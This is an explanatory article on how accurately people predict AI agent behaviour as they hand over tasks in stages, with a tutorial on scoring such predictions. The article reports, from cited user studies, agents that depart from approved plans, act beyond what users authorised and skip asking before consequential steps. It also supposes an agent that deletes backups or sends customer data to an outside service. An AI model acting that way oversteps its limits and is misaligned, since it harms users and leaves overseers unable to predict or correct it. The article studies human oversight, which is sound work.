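# How well people predict what an AI system will do as they hand over tasks in stages

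## Handing over a task in stages, and what must be predicted at each stage

An AI agent is an AI system that acts through tools, for example by running code or sending messages, as well as answering questions. People can hand work to an agent in stages. They may start by taking its advice, then approve actions it proposes, and finally let it work while nobody watches. At each stage they have fewer chances to check what the agent will do before it acts, so they rely more on their own predictions. Whether those predictions are accurate enough for each stage is an empirical question. It bears on the worry about loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer prevent, stop or correct what AI systems do.

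Researchers have not agreed on what counts as an agent, which can affect what users expect one to do. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, compare the definitions of two leading AI companies. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic defines them as language models (the text-generating systems behind chatbots) that direct their own processes and use of tools. A user who has read only OpenAI's definition would expect a finished task, but might not know that the agent also decides how to do it. Lassiter and Bent also cite work by Shome and colleagues, who found that some users misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent. Some also hesitated to give it any instructions because they could not tell how far it would go.

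### One database under five arrangements

Suppose an office manager has to clean up her company's database of 40,000 customer records, in which some customers appear twice and some addresses are years old. She can use an AI system for this under five arrangements. Each arrangement, called a handover stage, fixes what the system may do alone and when a person reviews its work.

In the most cautious arrangement, the system only advises. The manager pastes in two records and asks whether they belong to the same customer, and the system answers yes. Nothing in the database changes until she changes it, so she needs to judge only whether this answer is right. Predicting whether the system will succeed at a task is called outcome prediction, and here it is about as easy as it can be, because she has one answer to judge and can phone the customer to check it. But the arrangement works only if the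 agent does nothing beyond advising. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026), a collection of complaints about agents from Reddit, includes one from a user who wanted only recommendations but whose agent began rewriting the text.

Next she lets the agent write the database commands but approves or denies each one. She can read each command before it runs, so she has to predict only what it will do to the data. She might approve "Delete every customer with no order since 2019" without remembering that it could delete customers on ten-year prepaid contracts, who have no reason to order anything.

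Commands that are acceptable individually can also be harmful together. Exporting customer addresses to a file may be fine, and so may sending files to an outside address-checking service, but doing both can give an outsider the whole customer list. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an experiment on this problem. Eighty volunteers acted as reviewers, with 20 assigned to each of four screens, and each made 12 approve-or-deny decisions. The plainest screen left out the details of the command, the policy that applied and the agent's earlier actions. Two of the more detailed screens gave the same facts, but one listed the agent's history in time order, while the other linked the earlier actions to the new one and showed their cumulative consequence. The experiment focuses on the difficulty of seeing where a sequence of actions is heading, which is harder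 than judging whether a single command looks safe.

In the middle arrangement, the agent writes a plan of, say, twelve steps, the manager approves it, and the agent carries it out. She now needs to predict what the agent will do, whether or not it succeeds. This action prediction can be wrong even when the outcome prediction is right. For example, the agent might deliver the clean database she expected, but only after emailing 3,000 customers for their addresses, which she didn't expect. Mittal and colleagues cite work by Pochampally and colleagues on "delegation regret", which found that users often regretted handing over a task when the agent went beyond what they had authorised, even when they rated the final output a success.

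Users often complain that agents depart from the plan. Mittal and colleagues paraphrase one user as saying, "I approve the plan, then it quietly does something else." They sorted 6,623 reported failures into 23 categories, and deviation from the expected course, such as an agreed plan, made up 11.5% of them. That figure doesn't measure how often agents depart from a plan, because users don't post about the runs that went as agreed. To check this weakness, the researchers asked 73 experienced users which failures they had encountered. How common a failure was on Reddit did not correlate with how many of those users had experienced it.

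A plan also doesn't cover every situation. If the address-checking service is down, the manager has to predict whether the agent will wait, skip the step, or find another service and send the data there. This is a counterfactual prediction, a forecast of how the system's answer or action would change if its input changed. The manager may be unable to make it even after watching the agent follow ten plans exactly, because the service was up each time.

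Under the fourth arrangement, she approves nothing in advance but watches the log and can stop the run. She needs to know early when the run will go wrong. If the agent merges 2,000 records a minute and she takes thirty seconds to recognise a bad merge, another thousand records have changed before she can stop it. A correct judgment that would have been useful at the plan stage is of little use to her here if it comes late.

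In the survey of 73 users, Mittal and colleagues found that people rated the most severe failures as the hardest to notice. People who had experienced a failure thought it was easier to notice than people who only considered it plausible did. These ratings are opinions, with 14 to 17 people rating each category, and nobody had to catch a live error.

In the final stage, the agent runs alone every night, and the manager no longer reviews individual runs, though they may read a summary in the morning. The manager now has to predict whether, or how often, the agent will do something uncommon and harmful across all its runs, which is called rare-event prediction. Personal experience is a poor guide to this. Suppose the agent overwrites the backups in one run out of 10,000, and that runs are independent. A manager who has watched 50 runs had about a 0.5% chance of seeing it happen. A vendor that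 runs the same agent nightly for 200 companies does 73,000 runs a year and should expect about seven such accidents.

### More delegation is not one quantity

Between the advice and the nightly run, the manager increased four things. The job grew from one answer to a night's work, and the agent's permissions grew from none to deleting records. The time between her reviews went from seconds to a day or more, and the agent became free to choose its own method. These four often increase together, but they don't have to.

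Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, distinguish autonomy from agency. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's designers let it operate without user involvement, and agency as the capacity to carry out intentional actions, which depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that can only call a calculator, but does so all day without supervision, has high autonomy and low agency. The reverse is true of an agent that has many tools but stops to ask for feedback. In the database example, one agent might read records all night but be unable to change any, while another has full administrator rights but shows the manager every command first. It isn't obvious which of these counts as "more delegation", but they pose different prediction problems. The manager's prediction of what the read-only agent will do can be vague, because that agent can do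 so little.

Freedom over method is the hardest of the four to limit. Mittal and colleagues argue that users cannot avoid granting it, because they hand over tasks in short, under-specified sentences and the agent has to fill in the rest. In the posts they studied, from January 2025 to June 2026, failures to follow instructions or plans fell from about 31% to 21% of reported failures, while complaints about agents that ran on without progress, wasted resources or stopped early made up a growing share. They suggest one possible explanation, that agents got better at following instructions and users responded by giving them bigger jobs. If so, users moved on to tasks where the agent surprised them in different ways, and did not simply get better at predicting it.

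This makes it hard to compare how well people predict at different stages. If the manager's forecasts get worse after she stops approving single commands, the cause could be the new arrangement, the longer job or the extra permissions. Some recent experiments separate these possible causes. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) kept the work constant by having every participant go through the same 18 actions by an assistant in one simulated day of email, calendar and travel. One group allowed or denied each action. For a second group, the assistant took the actions it judged to fit the request and asked about the rest. A third group wrote standing rules before the day began. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) varied user involvement in planning and in execution separately, so that users took part in one, both or neither.

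Advice on how to move between stages tends to be less careful about what must be predicted. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) recommends starting with human approval and giving agents more responsibility as they "demonstrate reliable performance" within set limits, with monitoring and rollback throughout. This is sensible, but a record of good outcomes under the old limits doesn't show whether anyone can predict what the agent will do with wider permissions and less oversight. The person deciding whether to give it more responsibility needs that prediction.

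### Two scales of autonomy

Engineers were ranking degrees of automation long before language models existed. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) built on a ten-level scale that goes back to Sheridan and Verplank. At level 1 the computer offers no help. It offers a full set of options at level 2, a short list at level 3, and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto before it goes ahead. From level 7 upwards the computer acts by itself. It always informs the person at level 7, only on request at level 8, only when its own rules call for it at level 9, and not at all at level 10.

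Parasuraman and his co-authors also saw that a single level can't describe a whole system. They split the work into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and each function can have its own level. For example, an agent could search the database for duplicates by itself while the manager decides on every merge.

Feng and colleagues describe an agent's autonomy by what remains for the user to do. They consider one agent, with the same model, tools and request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI, under five user roles. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any point. A consultant comments on the plan and can pause the run but cannot take control. An approver hears from the agent only when the agent is stuck or needs a signature. An observer can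 read the logs and press an emergency off-switch. Since the agent is the same in all five cases, its developers choose its level of autonomy, which does not rise automatically with capability.

The two scales fit the database example only loosely:

| Arrangement for the database | Nearest level on the ten-level scale | Nearest user role in Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The system advises | 2 to 4 | Operator |
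| A person approves each action | 5 | Operator |
| A person approves a plan | 5, applied to the whole plan | Collaborator or consultant |
| A person watches and can interrupt | 6 or 7 | Consultant if she can pause the run, observer if she can only switch it off |
| The agent runs alone | 8 to 10 | Observer |

The word "approver" can mislead readers who move between the two schemes. In the scheme of Feng and colleagues, someone who approves every action is still an operator. An approver has handed over far more, because the agent settles everything except blockers and consequential actions, and somebody has to decide which actions are consequential. The manager can list some in advance, such as any deletion or any login screen, but she has to predict when the agent will ask about anything she leaves off the list. Feng and colleagues treat this as an open problem, along with rubber-stamping,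 where a disengaged user approves without reading. In the Reddit complaints, 4.2% of the reported failures were failures to ask before a consequential step and 1.2% were needless questions, though people are probably more likely to post about the first kind.

Both scales describe who decides, who acts and who is told, not how well people can predict what the system will do. Predictability may fall at higher levels of either scale, but a narrow agent that does one routine job unsupervised every night could be easier to predict than a versatile one that asks permission for everything.

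### What people want to keep

Users also seem to want to delegate some tasks more fully than others. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 US adults about 45 tasks an agent might do, from booking travel to supporting someone in emotional distress. Each person rated nine tasks, one from each of nine areas of life, for 2,601 ratings in total. Respondents wanted the AI to do the entire task in 15.0% of cases and none of it in 16.0%. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average desire for automation was 2.40 for travel and 1.51 for mental health.

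The researchers draw four separate dimensions from these answers. Execution is how much of the task the AI performs, collaboration is how far the person stays involved, and leadership is how much the AI directs the work. Authority is whether consequential actions still need a person's approval or remain open to review and override. After adjustment for trust, the area of life and other factors, the wish for collaboration had no detectable association with the wish for automation, which suggests that collaboration is not just the opposite of automation. In the same analysis, a one-point rise in the wish for AI leadership went with a 0.20-point rise in the wish for automation.

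The evidence that authority is a separate dimension is weaker. It comes from the open-ended answers, where one respondent wanted an agent to work "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes". Wheeler and colleagues call this bounded autonomy and describe it as a common preference, but only 8.8% of the codable answers explicitly kept a right of review, choice or override. Far more asked for help or joint work (66.2%) or for the AI to carry the task out (48.0%), and about a quarter asked for both. People may have assumed they would have the final say without writing it down, so 8.8% probably understates how many want it, but it is still a small base for a general claim. The scenarios were also hypothetical, and most respondents already knew AI systems well.

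The distinction is still useful for prediction. Someone who hands over execution but keeps authority, like the respondent who wanted to approve major changes, has to know in advance which changes will be major or trust the agent to flag them.

### Prediction, trust, reliance and explanation

Most research on people and AI agents measures things that are close to prediction and easily mistaken for it, such as trust. The manager may trust the agent completely and have no idea which records it will merge tonight. A colleague who distrusts it may predict its mistakes better than she can, because he has noticed that it merges any two people who share an address.

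People may trust an AI system and still not hand a task over to it fully. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026), 56 people, most of them computer science and engineering students, inspected what they took to be an AI system's answers to questions about short videos. After each answer, they rated their trust and chose what they would do with a similar task in future: reject the AI's help, use it and check, or delegate fully. Delegation rose with trust, but in 79.3% of the high-trust trials, people still chose to check the AI's work or do without its help.

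Reliance is what a person does with the system's output. If the manager approves the last 300 merges because she wants to go home, she is relying on the agent without having predicted anything about its work. In the video study, the odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation rose by about 22% with each further task, while trust showed no such trend. Chiatti and colleagues cannot tell whether learning, growing comfort or fatigue caused this, and they asked about intentions for a future task, not actual handovers. Still, something other than growing trust seems to have led people to choose stronger delegation.

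An explanation is an account of why the system did what it did. Suppose the agent's explanation for merging two records is that their phone numbers matched, and the manager finds this convincing. She can test whether it helps her predict the agent by changing one of the phone numbers in a copy of the data, writing down what she expects the agent to do, and then running it. A convincing explanation that fails this test may do harm, because it can make her more willing to delegate. Half of the participants in the video study got an editable graph of the objects and events behind the answer. They were more willing to delegate, but their delegation matched their trust no better than the other participants' did. The groups were small and uneven, so this is only weak evidence. Wheeler and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, which also suggests that explanations can make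 people follow an AI system's recommendations more often without making the person and the system more accurate together.

### Has anyone followed the same people through the stages?

Searches of preprints from 2025 onwards found no study in which the same people predict the same agent's behaviour as they move from one handover stage to the next. The searches covered only recent work on AI agents, and decades of older research on automation might hold a precedent. For example, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* compared several degrees of automation in a control task and recorded how aware the operators were of what was happening.

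*DoubleAgents* (2025) is the closest recent match. Ten people worked with an agent to schedule a seminar, in two sessions on consecutive days, while the system adapted to their policies and email templates. Before the first session and after each one, they answered questions about their trust in the system, how well they expected it to match their wishes, and how comfortable they were with automated planning and execution. Few studies follow the same people over time like this. But people can grow more comfortable handing tasks to an agent without getting better at predicting what it will do.

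Other study designs look at different levels of delegation but don't measure how well people predict the agent's actions. In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025), an agent sends messages in a discussion while the user approves every message, approves only those that might contain sensitive information, or can only watch. These conditions come close to three of the manager's five arrangements, but the study measures privacy concerns and trust. Chiatti and colleagues propose logging how much of a task people hand over, what they check afterwards and whether they take control back. They have not yet run that study, and it would record what people delegate, not what they predict. Adding a few questions to either design, such as "What will it do next?" before the agent acts, would produce data on prediction.

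Without such data, researchers have to compare different people, who worked with different agents on different tasks, to find out whether people get worse at predicting an agent's actions as they move from approving its plans to letting it run alone. Any gap between the groups could come from differences in the people, agents or tasks.

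## How to score people's predictions of an AI system

If researchers asked people at each handover stage what an agent would do, they would also need a suitable way to score the answers. With the wrong scoring method, someone can seem to have become worse at predicting the agent when only the tasks have changed.

The simplest score is percentage correct:

percentage correct = 100 × (number of correct predictions ÷ number of predictions)

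Suppose an agent succeeds at 90 of 100 tasks. Before each task, forecaster A gives the agent a 90% chance of success. Forecaster B looks at each task first, and gives the agent a 95% chance on 80 tasks, of which it succeeds at 78, and a 60% chance on the other 20, of which it succeeds at 12. If the forecasters have to answer yes or no, both say yes every time, because all their probabilities are above 50%, and both are right 90% of the time.

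But B's forecasts help identify which tasks will fail. An office manager who checked only the 20 tasks that worried B would find eight of the ten failures. A's forecasts wouldn't help her choose which tasks to check.

### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

To give B credit for this, a score has to use the probabilities themselves. Write p for the stated probability of success and y for what happened, with y = 1 for a success and y = 0 for a failure. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between them:

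Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Lower is better. A perfect forecaster gets 0, someone who is always certain and always wrong gets 1, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. The two forecasters' scores work out as follows:

| Forecaster | Stated chance of success | Result | Tasks | Squared error per task | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | Success | 90 | 0.0100 | 0.900 |
| A | 90% | Failure | 10 | 0.8100 | 8.100 |
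| B | 95% | Success | 78 | 0.0025 | 0.195 |
| B | 95% | Failure | 2 | 0.9025 | 1.805 |
| B | 60% | Success | 12 | 0.1600 | 1.920 |
| B | 60% | Failure | 8 | 0.3600 | 2.880 |

A's errors add up to 9.0 and B's to 6.8. Over 100 tasks, that gives Brier scores of 0.090 for A and 0.068 for B.

The Brier score comes from weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his version runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the score used today for a yes-or-no event. Anyone comparing old and new studies has to check which version each one uses.

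The logarithmic score looks only at the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

logarithmic score = average of −ln(probability given to what happened)

Lower is again better, and B again scores better than A, with 0.235 against 0.325. The two scores differ most for events that a forecaster thinks very unlikely. Suppose one person gives a 1% chance that the agent will delete the backups, another gives 0.01%, and the agent deletes them. Their Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.980 and 0.9998, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 9.2. If a third person said 0%, their logarithmic score would be infinite, and their average would stay infinite however many good forecasts they made.

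*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) compared four published sets of solar flare forecasts. One set, from a Korean agency, had an infinite logarithmic score but came third of the four on the Brier score. For predictions of rare and serious harm, there is a good case for the logarithmic score because it treats 1% and 0.01% as very different claims, but researchers who use it would have to stop people from answering 0%.

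### Why stating one's true belief gives the best score

People can adjust their answers to get a better score. Brier worried that weather forecasters would do this by "hedging" or "playing the system", and he wanted a scoring method that gave them no reason to.

Suppose the manager believes that a task has a 70% chance of success. If she says 70%, she can expect a Brier score of 0.21, which is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49. If she says 100% to sound confident, she can expect 0.30, and if she says 50% to be safe, 0.25. More generally, if she believes the probability is p and says q:

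expected Brier score = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

She cannot change p(1 − p), which comes from the uncertainty of the task. The other term, (q − p)², is the penalty for stating a probability she doesn't believe, as *Generating Probabilities From Numerical Weather Forecasts by Logistic Regression* (2009) also shows. It is zero only when q equals p.

Other scores that look just as reasonable don't have this property. If researchers averaged the distance between the probability and the outcome without squaring it, the manager could expect an error of 0.42 for saying 70% and only 0.30 for saying 100%, so she would do better by exaggerating.

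Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if no other answer has a better expected score than the forecaster's true belief, and strictly proper if every other answer has a worse one. The Brier and logarithmic scores are strictly proper. Percentage correct is proper but not strictly proper, because a manager who thinks a yes is 70% likely would get the same score by saying 51% or 99%, which also count as predicting yes.

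The argument depends on the forecaster wanting the lowest expected score. If researchers give a prize only to the best forecaster in a group, someone can gain by making extreme forecasts and hoping to get lucky. Paying each person according to her own score is safer.

### Comparing stages with different success rates

A Brier score of 0.090 means little without knowing how hard the tasks were to predict. A skill score compares it with a reference forecast, and here the reference is the base rate, the overall share of tasks that succeed:

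skill score = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score ÷ Brier score from always stating the base rate)

In the example the base rate is 90%, and always predicting 90% gives a score of 0.090. A's skill score is therefore 0, and B's is 1 − 0.068 ÷ 0.090, or about 24%. A perfect forecaster would get 100%, and anyone who does worse than the base rate would get a negative skill score.

Now suppose the manager moves to a later handover stage and gives the agent 100 harder tasks, and it succeeds at only 60. A learns the new base rate and predicts a 60% chance of success every time. A's accuracy falls from 90% to 60%, and A's Brier score worsens from 0.090 to 0.240. But at both stages A was unable to tell which tasks the agent would fail, so A's skill score stays at zero. Raw accuracy and Brier scores therefore cannot be compared across stages.

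Percentage correct can also hide a failure. Suppose A doesn't notice that the tasks have become harder and keeps saying 90%. A still answers yes every time and is right 60% of the time, the same as the forecaster who learned the new base rate. But A's Brier score is now 0.330, and the skill score is about −38%. Someone who stays as confident in a hard stage as in an easy one may make this mistake.

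Researchers can calculate the new base rate only after the tasks are done, so forecasters could not have known it for certain. If researchers used the old 90% as the reference instead, a forecaster who switched to 60% in time would have a skill score of about 27%. Both choices are defensible. Using the new base rate shows whether people can tell tasks within a stage apart, while using the old one also gives them credit for recognising that the new stage is harder. Brier made a similar point about rain. In his set of ten occasions it rained three times, and a forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored slightly better than one who relied on a long-run figure of 20%.

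Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally not proper, even when they are based on a proper score. The events being predicted affect the reference, even though the forecaster's answers don't, and this can create a small incentive to hedge. They cite Murphy's finding that the benefit of hedging on the Brier skill score becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows. Researchers can avoid the problem by paying people based on the plain Brier score and using the skill score only to report results.

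### Calibration and discrimination

A person can predict badly because her probabilities are too high or too low, or because she can't tell which cases are more likely to have the outcome she is predicting. Calibration means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 60% of the tasks that someone gives a 60% chance of success should succeed. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to cases where the event happens than to cases where it doesn't.

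A is perfectly calibrated and has no discrimination at all. B is almost perfectly calibrated, since the 60% tasks succeeded 60% of the time and the 95% tasks succeeded 97.5% of the time, and B can also discriminate. Dimitriadis and colleagues split the Brier score into these parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Uncertainty is the score from always stating the base rate. A's score is 0 − 0 + 0.0900 = 0.0900, and B's is 0.0005 − 0.0225 + 0.0900 = 0.068. B's advantage comes from discrimination, the 0.0225 term.

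Miscalibration is easier to correct than poor discrimination, so it helps to know which is causing a bad score. In the solar flare comparison, the Korean forecasts had a slightly better Brier score than a set from Trinity College Dublin (0.184 against 0.193). The Dublin forecasts had more discrimination (0.052 against 0.035) but scored worse overall because they were more miscalibrated (0.034 against 0.007). If someone had corrected the probabilities in both sets, the Dublin forecasts could have scored better. Similarly, a manager who says 95% whenever the agent succeeds 80% of the time can learn to say 80%. But if she gives the same answer for every task, this kind of correction won't help her tell which tasks the agent is more likely to complete.

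Measuring calibration is harder when people use many different probabilities. Researchers usually group the answers, for example into those between 60% and 70%, and compare each group with how often the event happened. Dimitriadis and colleagues object that the result can change with the choice of groups. They instead use an algorithm that chooses the groups so that the estimated frequency of the event never falls as the stated probability rises.

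The most common measure of discrimination is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. ROC stands for "receiver operating characteristic". To draw the curve, researchers choose a threshold, treat every probability above it as a yes, and plot the share of events that the forecaster caught against the share of non-events that she wrongly called events. They then repeat this for every threshold. The area also has a simple meaning. Take one task that succeeded and one that failed, both at random:

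AUC = probability that the successful task had the higher forecast + ½ × probability of a tie

The example has 90 × 10 = 900 such pairs. B put 624 in the right order and 24 in the wrong order, and gave both tasks the same forecast in the other 252. B's AUC is therefore 0.83. A gave both tasks the same forecast in every pair, so A's AUC is 0.5, the value for no discrimination.

AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts. If B had said 2% and 1% instead of 95% and 60%, the AUC would still be 0.83, although the forecasts would be absurd. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) notes that measures of discrimination, unlike the Brier score, are not proper scoring rules. So researchers should not report AUC alone or base people's pay on it.

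### Warnings and approvals

Often the manager doesn't give a probability at all. She approves a command or stops it. For such decisions, psychologists use d-prime (written d′), a measure from signal detection theory, which studies how people tell a signal from background noise. If the signal is a harmful command, the hit rate H is the share of harmful commands that she stops, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of harmless commands that she stops by mistake:

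d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a rate into standard deviations on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A d′ of 0 means she can't tell harmful commands from harmless ones, and a higher d′ means she tells them apart better. If forecaster B's 20 doubtful tasks count as warnings of failure, B has a hit rate of 8 in 10 and a false-alarm rate of 12 in 90, which gives a d′ of about 1.95.

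The measure d′ separates the ability to tell cases apart from the general readiness to say yes. Most simpler measures mix the two, as Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) explain in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*. They give the example of factory inspectors, who often find fewer faulty items towards the end of a shift, usually because they become less ready to call an item faulty, not less able to see the faults. A remedy for poor detection would then fail. A manager who stops fewer harmful commands after months of approvals could have either problem. She may need better information if she has stopped understanding the commands, but more information may not change anything if she understands them and approves them out of habit.

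d′ is unaffected by a person's readiness to say yes only if the evidence they use is normally distributed for both signal and noise, with the same spread. Stanislaw and Todorov consider the equal-spread assumption particularly doubtful. The formula is also undefined for someone who never gives a warning, because z(0) is infinite. A common fix is to add half a case to each of the four counts (hits, misses, false alarms and correct approvals). This gives forecaster A, who never warned of a failure, a d′ of about 0.85, only because there were far fewer failures than successes. So when few commands are harmful, the adjusted d′ can be positive even for someone who can't tell which ones are.

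The skill score removes the credit for stating the base rate, but it can still change with the base rate when discrimination stays the same. Suppose B moves to the harder stage and still flags 80% of the failures and 13% of the successes. B's d′ and AUC stay the same. But if B states the correct probability for flagged and unflagged tasks at both stages, the skill score rises from 25% to 44% because failures are more common at the harder stage. A study that compares stages should therefore report discrimination alongside the skill score. Even then, discrimination could fall because the tasks at the new stage are more alike and so harder to tell apart.

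Some errors are also worse than others. Suppose missing a failed task is four times as bad for the manager as checking a good one needlessly. She should then check every task with more than a 20% chance of failure. With A's forecasts, she checks nothing and misses ten failures, which is as bad as 40 needless checks. With B's, she misses two failures and checks 12 good tasks needlessly, which is as bad as 20 needless checks.

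If a missed failure is 20 times as bad as a needless check, the threshold for checking a task falls to just under 5%. B gave 80 of the tasks a 5% chance of failure, so she now checks everything, for a total loss of 90 units. If she had stated the true figure, 2.5%, she would have skipped those 80 tasks and reduced her loss to 52. Her calibration error added only 0.0005 to her Brier score, but here it adds 38 units to her loss. Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend plotting a forecaster's average loss at every threshold, so that readers can look up the threshold that fits their own situation. The Brier score is the area under that curve, so it averages the loss over all thresholds.

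### Errors over many steps

So far each prediction has stood alone. But to approve a plan or leave the agent running, the manager has to foresee a whole sequence of actions. If she predicts each step with accuracy a, and her errors are independent, then:

chance of predicting all n steps correctly = aⁿ

A person who predicts each step with 98% accuracy gets every step of a 12-step plan right about 78% of the time, and every step of a 50-step run right about 36% of the time. To get nine in ten of the 50-step runs completely right, she would need about 99.8% accuracy per step. Someone who predicts very well when approving single actions could therefore predict long runs badly without having become any worse at predicting each step.

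Independence is a convenient assumption, but errors may cluster in a few strange runs. In the extreme case, the manager predicts 98% of runs perfectly and gets every step wrong in the rest, so her accuracy is 98% both per step and per run. An early mistake can also make later predictions wrong. If she doesn't foresee that the agent will switch to another address-checking service at step 6, her predictions for steps 7 to 50 may no longer apply. So researchers can't calculate per-run accuracy from per-step accuracy and have to measure both.

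A manager's score also depends on how researchers ask the question. They could show her what the agent did after each step and ask her to predict only the next one, which is close to her position when she approves single actions. Or they could ask her to predict the whole run before it starts, as she must when she approves a plan. A lower score on the second question than on the first wouldn't be fair evidence that delegation made her worse at predicting. To separate the effect of delegation from the effect of the question, researchers could ask both questions about the same runs. They could also record the step at which her forecast first goes wrong, which is more informative than a pass or fail for the whole run.

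Routine steps can inflate accuracy per step. If 95% of an agent's actions are reading records, someone who always predicts "it will read a record" is right 95% of the time. The manager's 98% means only that she makes two errors per 100 steps instead of five, and the steps she gets wrong may include all the deletions.

### When a predicted action counts as correct

Suppose the manager predicts that the agent will delete the older of two duplicate records, but it merges them and moves the old one to an archive. Her prediction was wrong if only the exact action counts, but right if equivalent actions count and the customer list ends up the same. However, if the customer had asked the company to erase their old address, the archived copy could be a legal problem, and the two actions would not be equivalent.

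Researchers who study answers instead of actions face a milder version of this problem. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, had a language model predict other language models' answers to questions about short passages of text. They scored each prediction by exact match and by F1, which measures how many words the predicted and actual answers share. The size of the results depended on which score they used. For one model, step-by-step reasoning improved the predictions by 18.4 points on exact match and 22.4 on F1.

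Word overlap makes sense for names and dates, but it would be a poor way to score actions. "Delete inactive customer records" and "do not delete inactive customer records" have an F1 of 0.8, although they mean opposite things.

The right level of detail depends on what the manager has to decide. When she approves single commands, the exact command can matter, because a small change in its conditions can select different customers. When she approves a plan, she can usually accept any method that has the same effects and stays within the permissions she gave. When the agent runs alone, she mostly needs to foresee consequences, such as whether it will email any customers or delete more than 100 records. She can give a probability for each of these yes-or-no questions, and researchers can grade her answers with the Brier score. However, somebody has to think of the right questions in advance,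 and the agent may do something that none of them cover.

Vague predictions can also inflate scores. "It will use the database" is nearly always right but isn't useful. If researchers accept broader answers at later stages, people will seem to predict long runs as well as they predict single commands. To prevent this, researchers should decide which actions count as equivalent before seeing any predictions, and report how often a simple default guess would have been correct under the same rule.

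### Predictions with and without an explanation

Some experiments test whether an explanation helps people predict an AI system. Simulatability is how well an observer can predict a model's outputs. In the usual design, the observer sees a question and the model's answer, and then has to predict its answer to a slightly different question. This is a counterfactual prediction. The observer does it without the model's explanation and then with it, and the difference in accuracy is the simulatability gain:

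simulatability gain = accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation

It is essential to also measure how accurately people predict without the explanation. Some earlier work measured accuracy only with explanations, so its results can't show whether people predicted well because the explanation helped or because the question was easy.

Even with a baseline, the gain can mislead. An observer who starts at 60% accuracy can improve by up to 40 points, while one who starts at 90% can improve by only 10. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore divide the gain by the largest improvement possible. They call the result Normalized Simulatability Gain, or NSG:

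NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation) ÷ (1 − accuracy without explanation)

An observer whose accuracy rises from 60% to 76% and one whose accuracy rises from 90% to 94% both have an NSG of 0.4, because the explanation removed 40% of their errors. An NSG of 1 means that the observer predicts perfectly with the explanation, 0 means that the explanation made no difference, and a negative value means that it misled the observer. NSG is a skill score computed from accuracy, with the observer's predictions without an explanation as the reference. It therefore has the same weakness as percentage correct, in that it ignores confidence, so an explanation that raises someone's confidence in the right answer from 55% to 95% adds nothing to the score.

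NSG becomes unstable when the baseline is high. If an observer is already right 98% of the time, a change of one percentage point in accuracy moves NSG by 50 points. The scale is also lopsided, because an explanation that lowers accuracy from 90% to 60% has an NSG of −300%. NSG is also an average, so it can be positive while some explanations badly mislead people. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that NSG may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case.

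Some of the remaining errors come from variation in the model's answers, not from the explanation. If a model may answer the same question differently each time, nobody can predict it perfectly. Mayne and colleagues asked two models the same questions many times and calculated the score of an ideal observer who always picked each model's most likely answer. That observer would have reached an NSG of 77.8% for one model and 91.0% for the other, while the actual values were about 35%. Other scores are limited in the same way. If an agent waits in 70% of runs when a service is down and skips the step in the rest, the best possible forecaster is right only 70% of the time. Researchers should therefore run the agent several times on the same task before attributing an error to the forecaster.

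The results also depend on the changed questions. If the change is too large, the observer needs facts that the explanation doesn't contain. Mayne and colleagues repeat an example in which a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea. If the observer must then predict whether the model thinks a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, they have to guess what it believes about dollar bills. To keep the changes realistic, Mayne and colleagues paired real cases from existing datasets, such as two patients who differed in at most two recorded features. But their observers were language models, so their NSG values don't measure how much the explanations would help people.

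Observers may also just assume that the model will give the same answer again. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, call this anchoring and measure it as the share of predictions that repeat the model's first answer. A high share can be reasonable, because many small changes to a question shouldn't change the answer. But if the model's answer stays the same on most test questions, an observer who always repeats the first answer will score well without understanding the model. A test needs enough cases where the model changes its answer, and researchers should report accuracy on those separately.

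### Whether people know how well they predict

A manager who predicts the agent badly but knows it can keep approving each command. One who predicts equally badly but thinks she does it well may let the agent run alone. To tell them apart, researchers can ask people after a block of predictions how many they got right:

overestimation = guessed number correct − true number correct

If a person guesses that 18 of her 20 predictions were right, but only 12 were, she overestimated her performance by 6. This measure differs from calibration, which compares the probabilities she gave with what the agent did. People can make this guess even if they gave no probabilities.

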